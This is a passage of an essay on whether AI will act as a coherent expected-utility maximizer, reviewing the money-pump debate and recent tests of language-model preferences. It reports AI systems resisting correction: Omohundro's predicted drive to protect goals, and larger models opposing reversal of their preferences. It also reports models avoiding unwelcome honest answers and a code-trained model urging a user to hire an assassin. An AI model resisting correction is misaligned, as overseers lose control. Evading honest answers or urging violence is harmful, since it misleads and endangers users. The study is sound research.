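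Parkes and Wellman's 2015 remark about building a synthetic *homo economicus* describes what developers want. It supports the argument from selection but doesn't show that an AI would become rational by itself.

### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody has proved the theorem this argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The closest result is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which connects maximizing expected utility with avoiding dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But Wald's theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences. By Thornley's account, Omohundro's proof overlooked completeness.

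An agent with incomplete preferences has no ranking of some options, which is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a collector can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't decide with the dollar added, she has no ranking of the two.

This seems to expose her to a money pump. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and may swap them for the album, since she doesn't prefer either. She may then swap the album for the egg alone. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with the egg but not the dollar.

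Thornley's solution is for her never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album rather than take the egg alone. She isn't acting against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley showed that this rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind, provided that its definite preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. An agent can therefore avoid these losses without a complete ranking, and so without a utility function.

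The rule also makes the collector harder to predict. Whether she would trade the album for the egg depends on what she has turned down before, so a forecaster needs to know her history as well as her tastes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people always leave out some assumptions when they put a theorem into plain English, and that a theorem about money pumps is easy to prove. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If it would pay 2 dollars to move from the first situation to the second, and 3 to move from the second to the third, it must demand at least 5 to return to the first. Otherwise a trader could take it through all three situations and back at a profit. Thornley answered that this rules out circular preferences but doesn't establish that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah acknowledged that an agent able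 to price every move already has complete preferences. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

The philosopher Adam Bales found another gap, concerning continuity. An AI might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of some disaster. This violates continuity, but the AI never suffers a guaranteed loss, so the money-pump argument gives it no reason to change.

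Bales also doubts that advanced AI will remove every inconsistency in its preferences that someone could exploit with a money pump. An inconsistency does harm only if someone finds it and has the means to exploit it, and most people who cheat others do it in other ways, such as by lying. Removing inconsistencies takes effort that could go into something more useful, like learning to spot lies. And calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any realistic agent could perform.

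Repairing inconsistent preferences can even make an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To build a consistent successor, it has to choose one of these preferences to give up. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, and the original AI will see this as paying to be worse off. The benefit of removing such a circle is therefore less obvious than Omohundro assumed.

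### Whether maximizing utility rules anything out

An AI that maximizes expected utility may still behave nothing like the machines Omohundro described. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018) applies the vacuity charge to AI with the example of a robot that only twitches. The robot's behavior fits some utility function, as all behavior does, and nobody can take its money through a series of trades. But the robot has no use for more resources and no reason to protect itself.

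Shah concluded that Omohundro's predictions also depend on the assumption that the AI pursues goals in the ordinary sense. Omohundro had made this assumption at the outset by defining AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the AI's intelligence.

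One reply is that we can often find out what an agent would do in other circumstances. If a delivery robot takes the highway to a customer's house, that single trip is consistent with many goals. But suppose we know that it would take back roads if the highway were closed, and would drive to a different house if the customer moved. We can then conclude that it is trying to deliver the parcel, and predict that it will look for a way around a fallen tree. The twitching robot would fail this test because it does the same thing whatever happens.

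As in the tests on shoppers, this works only if we decide in advance what counts as an outcome. Shah accepted that the theory can be more informative when utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time, but he saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility will take this form. For example, an agent that cares about keeping promises cares how a situation came about as well as the situation itself.

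In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied that a forecaster wants to know which behavior is likely, and that coherence arguments can affect this without making any behavior impossible. She imagined an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. The program upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for less than the original membership offered.

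If the program is trying to get a good membership and save money, it is failing by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a preference that makes these purchases consistent. The program and its owner therefore both have a reason to change its behavior. Grace compared this to two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off.

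Grace also gave a reason to expect that such changes will make AI more goal-directed. Suppose an AI is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, than to start preferring some peculiar sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it will waste less and pursue the balls more effectively.

She did not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices that Allais discovered, despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Human experts keep some habits that hurt their performance for whole careers, as golfers do with birdie putts. An AI that can run thousands of tests on itself might find such a mistake much sooner, but it would still need a reason to use resources to fix it.

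Bales similarly thinks that efforts to make AI more capable will probably bring it closer to maximizing expected utility, particularly in situations that come up often or that other people could exploit. To make a useful forecast from this, we would also need to know something about the AI's goals, perhaps from how developers train current systems, and the original argument was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

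### What developers and users select for

Developers and users could make AI more consistent even if it never corrects itself. But economists have found that competition can reward traits other than rationality. In Blume and Easley's market model, a trader with mistaken beliefs can outlast a well-informed one by saving more.

Bales gives the example of a company that Alice, Bob and Carol run by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each of them can have consistent preferences, but the board's preferences are circular. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards vote this way. Either people rarely exploit such preferences, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

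Users may also prefer AI that has firm limits. In 2026 a critic of the argument described a trading program that makes the trade a pure profit-maximizer would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This program also maximizes a utility function, but one that depends on its actions as well as its profits. It earns the same as the profit-maximizer on legal trades, and a bank would probably rather use it than risk prosecution. Chess programs already work within similar limits. They play far better than any human but search only legal moves, which don't include hacking the opponent's computer.

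The critic admitted that such limits are hard to train. A trading firm knows its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Companies may also stop paying for limits if they think they are racing to build superintelligence. The argument from selection therefore depends heavily on what developers can measure. If they can measure results but not methods, they are more likely to produce something like Omohundro's machines.

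### The Apollo program as evidence

The remaining question is whether the model's record in economics is a reason to trust it about AI. In a written debate in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far predictive successes in economics support expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that "the Apollo space program is much deeper evidence for Utility". Evolution shaped people to survive on the savanna, yet they went to the moon. He thought the underlying pattern, weighing outcomes by how much you want them and how likely they are, is simple enough to work in situations very unlike the ones that produced it.

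Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions rarely seem new because people usually expect the same things from common sense. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops people from making money in one way, they will look for another. He also predicted that if developers train a large network until it can solve many new kinds of problems, the network will by default assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply the two when it divides its resources among competing plans.

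Ngo was not satisfied, because people easily overrate a theory that fits facts they already know, and advance predictions are the best protection against this. He also thought that a theory deep enough to describe superintelligent machines should already have revealed something unexpected about humans.

Yudkowsky objected that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, so we have to reason from what we know about them. He said that people who refuse to do this end up relying on theories they haven't stated. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person tries to work out which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests. He added that he was less confident than he would be about a prediction from thermodynamics. Nate Soares, who was moderating, suggested that the two disagreed about which kinds of observations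 support which conclusions, and they changed the subject.

The moon landing is good evidence that intelligent beings can pursue goals in environments they did not evolve for, which is a reason to worry about an AI with the wrong goals. But it is weak evidence that they maximize expected utility, because any theory on which people can make long plans and correct their mistakes would also allow for a moon landing. Humans reached the moon even though they sometimes fail to maximize expected utility, as when they make the Allais choices or punt on fourth down when they should go for it.

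Earlier in the debate, Ngo had pointed out that Yudkowsky's early writings focused on AI that improves itself, but deep learning had since produced powerful systems without this. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about what happens once an AI is capable enough was still correct, but other things had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Omohundro's argument about expected utility could likewise be right about where self-improvement eventually leads and still give a misleading picture of the AI systems that come before.

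In a later comment, Yudkowsky compared expected utility to calculus. Nobody expects calculus to make predictions of its own, though we do ask how we know that a particular equation describes the planets' motion. This is a reasonable view of the mathematics, but it means that we can't judge from the theory's elegance whether an AI will fit it.

### A test on bacteria

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, responded to Ngo's challenge with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often convert substance A into substance B and back, because its surroundings sometimes contain too much A and sometimes too much B. If converting A to B and back uses up energy, the bacterium should not run both reactions at once. More generally, Wentworth predicted that we can assign each substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it creates.

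A simple case shows what the prediction excludes. Suppose that turning A into B takes one unit of energy, and turning B back into A releases none that the cell can use. If both reactions are worthwhile, then

value of B ≥ value of A + value of energy

value of A ≥ value of B

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ value of energy, which is impossible if energy is worth anything to the cell. A bacterium that runs both reactions therefore fails the test, as the bread-and-milk shopper did.

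Wentworth had not seen any experiments on this. He expected some exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change. He predicted that when a cell seems wasteful, biologists will usually find that the waste has a purpose they had missed. This prediction could be used to excuse any failure of the theory, but he said that if biologists look for a purpose and find none, it would count heavily against the theory.

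Ngo called this a very useful example. But a success would show only that natural selection removes waste from chemistry that bacteria depend on all the time. That would support the argument from selection, but it would be little evidence of what an AI will do in a situation it has never encountered. Wentworth also noted that this version tests utility without probabilities. To test expected utility, he suggested looking at how organisms store resources such as fat for an uncertain future.

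Another participant suggested counting the successes of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as evidence. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will lead to on average, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Programs have learned to play Atari games this way. These successes show that maximizing expected utility is a good principle for designing such programs, but not that a program designed differently will come to follow it.

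The same disagreement came up in a later online dispute, when one person said that the theory had made many accurate predictions in economics and game theory and another asked for three. Reasonable answers would be the predictions about tennis players winning equally often when serving in either direction, Mexican girls staying in school and older workers taking a bonus to retire. But in each case the researchers knew, or could estimate, what people wanted and what their options were, so they did not have to predict behavior from intelligence alone.

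### Whether economists can treat AI as just another agent

The economist Robin Hanson defended a different use of the model. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's forecasts were full of black boxes that Hanson assumed were similar to humans. Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, replied that economists more often hear the opposite complaint. Their models commonly contain agents who live forever, know everything and never make mental mistakes, so as a first approximation an economist can't tell whether the agents are human or AI. He argued that every workable model contains false assumptions, and that it matters which ones would mislead us most in a given case.

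This resembles Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions, but Hanson also suggested that a model of AI should include additional abilities. AI systems could copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds and trade parts of their minds. They could also let others inspect their minds to show that they are honest.

Yudkowsky had argued that an economy of completely selfish humans would collapse or need far more policing. Hanson thought it would need somewhat more policing but would survive, because economists understand how selfish agents can cooperate. Omohundro and Hanson started from much the same rational agent, but Omohundro considered what one such agent would do to get resources, while Hanson considered many agents who hold one another to their agreements. We can't tell from the rational-agent model which account is closer to the truth, because that depends on how powerful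 the strongest AI is compared with everyone else. One reader of Hanson's essay doubted that superintelligent machines would go on respecting human property rights, and the assumption of rationality doesn't guarantee that they would.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more cautious than Hanson. They accept the economic model as a natural starting point, because developers build AI to achieve objectives and some experiments have found that language models behave like the rational agents in economics textbooks. But they deny that economists can simply relabel the people in their existing models as AI. Researchers know little about whether AI systems have stable preferences, or about how they form and revise beliefs. AI also changes so fast that findings about one generation may not apply to the next. And when many agents interact, small differences between AI and human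 behavior can lead to large differences in the overall result.

For example, AI shoppers will sometimes misjudge what their owners want. In a large market, these mistakes won't distort prices if they are independent and average out to zero. But AI shoppers might all favor the same marketplace, or a third party might manipulate them. If thousands of them run on the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

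An AI agent might also change its own preferences to get a better result. For example, if a buyer's agent can make itself unwilling to pay more than 50 dollars, and the seller can see this, the seller may have to accept 50. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions, though a summary published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), mentions exceptional systems that would want to modify them. Such systems may be less rare if AI agents often bargain with each other.

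Hadfield and Koh's most serious objection concerns goals. They compare training an AI to writing a contract for an employee, because no reward can specify everything a developer wants, just as no contract can cover every situation. In one experiment they cite, a language model trained to write insecure computer code also began suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. An economist who assumed that this model was maximizing something would still have had to find out what.

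## How closely current AI systems fit the model

Researchers can put thousands of choices to a language model cheaply, so they have begun giving AI the tests that economists use on shoppers and investors. The results bear on three separate questions: whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, whether they predict what it does in other settings, and whether they are aimed at distant outcomes. For example, an assistant could rank charities consistently but work no harder for its favorite, or work hard for its favorite today without any plan for next year.

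All of these studies came out before the strongest current models were available. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The most capable models tested in an August study of 20 models' revealed preferences were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### GPT-3.5's near-perfect score

In 2023 Chen and three co-authors had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods and tested its choices against GARP. The tasks covered risk, time, food and sharing with others. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the efficiency index averaged more than 0.997, so inconsistent choices wasted less than 0.3% of GPT-3.5's budget on average. The Dutch adults in Choi and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.881.

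This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than today's models. It was also weak evidence that GPT-3.5 weighed up its options, since splitting every budget equally earns a perfect score too. Andrews notes that the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and he suggests using more of both. More budgets would make the test harder to pass, but more goods alone would make it easier, according to Crawford and Tian's result. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with GARP much less after researchers gave them roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert".

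### Fitting a utility scale to pairs of options

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o, which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question several times, with the two outcomes in both orders, because a model does not always give the same answer.

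To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a spread of 1. The AI model should pick the first over the second 76 percent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 92 percent of the time. If it still usually picks the first over the second and the second over the third, but usually picks the third over the first, no set of utilities will fit its answers well, so the quality of the fit tests whether its choices are consistent.

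The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences within sets of three outcomes. A model answering at random would have them in a quarter of all sets, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

These answers were about imaginary outcomes and had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to do the tasks they chose. A model might choose between two Quora questions and then answer the one it chose, or choose between two pieces of professional work and then start on one. The researchers cut off the professional work after a short passage to save money, but the models had no advance information that this would happen.

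Wang and colleagues used a scale that chess players will recognize. Each option i gets a rating Rᵢ, and

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

The gap between a model's favorite and least favorite kinds of question was typically at least 600 points, and a 600-point lead means that the model picks the higher-rated option 97 percent of the time. Models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question only about 14 percent of the time.

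More capable models had fewer circular preferences (the correlation was −0.67 for the Quora questions). But some of this trend may come from position bias, because several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. If Llama 3.3 70B had no preference between two pieces of professional work, the odds that it would pick the first were about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always picked the first would in effect choose at random and have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend was weaker for the Quora questions and no longer statistically significant for the professional work.

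Wang and colleagues rightly argue that choices are inconsistent whatever the cause. But a forecaster can cancel out a position bias by asking each question in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, while this doesn't work for preferences that are really circular. The bias was also small in the strongest models tested. Between two equally attractive pieces of work, GPT-5.4 would pick the second about 61 percent of the time.

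### What happens when the options change slightly

Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will usually differ a lot, so a model can rank them without being very precise. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should choose each version at least as often as any less attractive version of the same outcome.

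Across 16 model configurations, the share of times a model chose an outcome rose or stayed level through all seven versions of that outcome in only 59.5 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 percent when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it, and was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both conditions. Yet when Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. The models could identify the better version, but their choices did not always reflect this when they compared the outcome with something else.

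The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But a model can pass easily if it ranks a statement above all seven versions, because its line is then flat and never falls. Opus 4.6's lines were notably flat on average, and it showed a clear upward trend less often than any other model, so its score may be high partly because the changes were too small to affect some of its choices. Reasoning also made upward trends less common in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so part of the benefit of reasoning may have come from flatter lines too.

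Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a clearer split between what models get right and what they get wrong. In July 2026 they reported asking twelve models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, to choose between investments such as these:

- A has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10 percent.
- B has an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent.

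A language model gives each possible next word a score and picks at random, with higher scores more likely. The formula is the same one that McFadden used for commuters:

odds of A over B = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature)

The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. Buchanan and Foster, unlike McFadden, could read the scores directly in models whose internal workings are public.

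The models ranked options transitively in nearly every case and almost never chose an investment with a lower return and more risk. All were averse to risk, but to different degrees. However, an option's score could change if it was moved to another position or if a third investment, plainly worse than one of the others, was added. Adding that investment should not change the odds between the original two.

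Suppose the temperature is 1 and moving an option lowers its score by 1 point. If the option led by 3 points before the move, the model's chance of choosing it falls from 95 to 88 percent, and an observer would hardly notice. If it led by half a point, its chance falls from 62 to 38 percent, and the model now usually chooses the other option. A forecaster can therefore trust these models' rankings when one option is clearly better, but not when the options are close.

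*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context affects models' shopping choices, as it does people's. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Some of this is reasonable, because a treat may be worth paying more for. Models also chose the premium product 36 percent more often when paying with a gift card than when paying from a checking account, which is harder to explain.

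### When a model may decline to choose

The tests described so far all forced models to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depends. The study first asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. It then gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to act on one value at the expense of another. Finally, it measured the correlation between the ranking of values from the abstract comparisons and the ranking from the dilemmas, where 1 would mean that the two were identical.

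The results depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in every comparison, the correlation between its ranking of values in the abstract and the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, because declining removed comparisons on which it had only a weak preference. But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation was close to zero or negative for many of them, because they declined so often that few choices were left for ranking their values.

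Among the 16 models with a capability score, the more capable models' choices agreed better with their values under the mixed rules, but not under the other two sets of rules. A study using only one set could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of capability.

Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell as evidence that forced choices are very sensitive to framing and task constraints. They also found that forced choices can hide incomplete preferences. A model that answers "it depends" may be like Thornley's collector, who has no ranking of the egg and the album but will appear to have one if a researcher makes her pick. Or the model may answer this way because the question leaves out a relevant detail, in which case adding it would reveal a preference.

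### Beliefs and costs in medical decisions

A model that makes a diagnosis has to combine a belief about whether the patient is ill with a view of how bad each mistake would be. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision (ill, not ill, or defer). To measure the models' view of mistakes, they worked out which penalties would best explain the decisions.

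For example, let a false alarm cost 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.4. The model should choose whatever has the lowest expected cost:

| Chance of illness | Cost of saying "ill" | Cost of saying "not ill" | Cost of deferring | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Not ill |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Defer |
| 70% | 0.30 | 2.80 | 0.40 | Ill |

Yamin and colleagues tested this on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The figures show how often each model made the decision that its beliefs and costs implied. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own earlier probability in the prompt and estimated the costs again.

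| Model | Using costs estimated from its decisions | Using costs it reported | With its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The estimated costs explained decisions much better than the models' own accounts of what they were minimizing. But the first column may overstate the fit, because some models deferred in nearly every case. An estimated cost of deferring close to zero would fit that pattern even if a model weighed nothing.

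The researchers also used their estimates to forecast the effects of changing the prompt. When they told models which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When they told models the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26, so the forecasts were no help. Seeing a probability in the prompt had also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions, and the models became less willing to defer. Lucas's objection applies because a forecaster who treated the estimated costs as fixed would have been wrong about the new conditions.

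Findings differ on whether models act on their beliefs. Andrews reports that an earlier paper by Yamin's group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), found that the probabilities models report do not fully explain their decisions. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to accept contracts behaved roughly rationally, given the chances of success they reported. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models on screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of experiments and playing Werewolf, a bluffing game, and concluded that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps predict what they do in such settings. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so stronger models may also do better on Yamin and colleagues' test.

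### Whether preferences carry over to other behavior

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version named an outcome that the model had ranked highly, and the other named one that it had ranked low. Other language models judged the results without knowing which was which. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

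| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| Favored outcome instead of a disfavored one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no reliable difference to the quality of their work. A plea for effort improved that work, so they could have done better, and they responded to harmful outcomes, so they did not ignore consequences altogether. A model might still ignore a prize because it doubts that the sponsor exists, or because developers trained it to do good work whatever the work is for. Either way, a forecaster who knew only the model's utilities would have wrongly expected better work for a favored cause.

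Models' preferences carry over to some of their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Naming a painting to save is much closer to the choices used to estimate those utilities than writing a better essay is.

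Games give a more direct test because other players' payoffs also depend on what a model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict what the models would do in the last round of several games. No later moves remain in that round, so a model has no strategic reason to hide its preferences. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model would get for itself.

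### The "hot mess" measure

Economists usually test for consistency by comparing one choice with another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead gave a model the same task at least 30 times and asked whether it failed in the same way each time. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make similar mistakes on every attempt, while one that is a "hot mess" should make different ones. They split the error into two parts:

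error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and four models each try four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
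| 6, 10, 6, 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 8, 11, 8, 11 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |

The last model is much more accurate than the third and its answers vary less, but its incoherence is higher because its bias has shrunk even more. A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic overall.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent.

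The results on scale were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the trend was noisy, and incoherence stayed the same or rose. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point on a curved surface, and variance made up more of their error as they grew. Letting models reason for longer or combining several attempts reduced incoherence.

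Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this only weakly. A model that doesn't know the answer to a physics question may guess differently each time, but a perfectly rational agent might do the same. A model that misreads a question the same way every time has high bias but no hidden goal. The models are also more than a year old, and the largest Qwen3 model tested had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Still, the results show that a model can become more capable without its remaining errors becoming more consistent.

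### Whether choices are aimed at distant outcomes

For Omohundro's predictions to hold, an AI must also care about later outcomes and treat earlier steps as means to them. Mazeika and colleagues tested a small part of this with 20 two-step situations. In one, the first starting point had a 70 percent chance of leading to a good result and the second a 20 percent chance. If the good result is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, but not when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

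Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and another sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum due in n months might be worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.1n. An agent with this curve would take 1,000 dollars now over 1,080 next month, since 1,080 / 1.1 is about 982. If both payments were a year further away, they would be worth about 455 and 470 dollars now, so the agent would plan to wait for the larger one, but after the year had passed it would change its mind and take the 1,000. This kind of curve therefore makes an agent likely to abandon its long-term plans, although Mazeika and colleagues point out that it also gives considerable weight to the distant future.

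Omohundro predicted that AI would protect its goals from change, and models' stated preferences provide some evidence for this. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their strongest preferences would later be reversed, but caution that this does not show that current models resist such changes. The larger models also disliked outcomes that would give them coercive power, which doesn't fit the idea that a capable agent will want power of any kind.

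Wang and colleagues came closer to observing what models do when nobody gives them a goal, by giving each model a computer with internet access and telling it that it had free time. More capable models were more active and covered more topics. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. But the sessions lasted at most ten turns, too few to reveal a long-term project, so there is much less evidence about distant goals than about consistency.

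### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Andrews proposes using the axioms of rational choice both to evaluate models and to train them. Nobody would have to supply the right answers, because a developer would generate artificial choice problems, check the model's answers for contradictions, and penalize the model in proportion to how serious the contradictions were.

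Andrews describes three penalties, one of which is for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60 percent chance to rain and a 50 percent chance to no rain. If it pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, it spends $1.10 to get back $1. Andrews's measure limits the total size of the bets to $1, which halves the loss, so the penalty would be 0.05.

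Another penalty uses GARP and equals 1 minus the efficiency index. The bread-and-milk shopper, whose index was 0.8, would have a penalty of 0.2.

The remaining penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, using a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. Suppose a cautious agent can buy tickets that each pay a dollar if tomorrow is wet or if it is dry:

| Budget | Price of a wet ticket | Price of a dry ticket | It buys |
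|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2 | $1 | 2 wet, 1 dry |
| $32 | $1 | $2 | 10 wet, 11 dry |

A cautious agent that cares only about money would not buy more of the ticket that costs twice as much unless it thought that outcome was at least twice as likely. The first purchase implies that the agent thought wet weather was at least twice as likely as dry, and the second implies the reverse. The purchases satisfy GARP, because 5 dollars was never enough to buy the second set of tickets. But if the agent's beliefs did not change between purchases, it was not maximizing expected utility. Andrews found no earlier tests of this kind on language models.

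Some evidence suggests that this kind of training would work. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. Andrews cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026) has the same aim.

A forecaster therefore has to ask why a model passes, because if a developer trained it on budget problems, a high GARP score may show only that it learned to solve them. Andrews suggests describing the same problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers, which would make a model that had learned only a narrow trick less likely to pass. He also stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

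One of the studies he cites offers some support for the argument from selection. In 2025 Chandak and co-authors rewarded a model for forecasting real events accurately. Its forecasts also ended up with fewer contradictions that a bettor could exploit, although the researchers had not trained it to avoid them. Contradictory forecasts cannot all be accurate, so rewarding accuracy discourages them. It is less clear that rewarding accuracy would also make preferences consistent, because a model can answer every factual question correctly and still have circular preferences.
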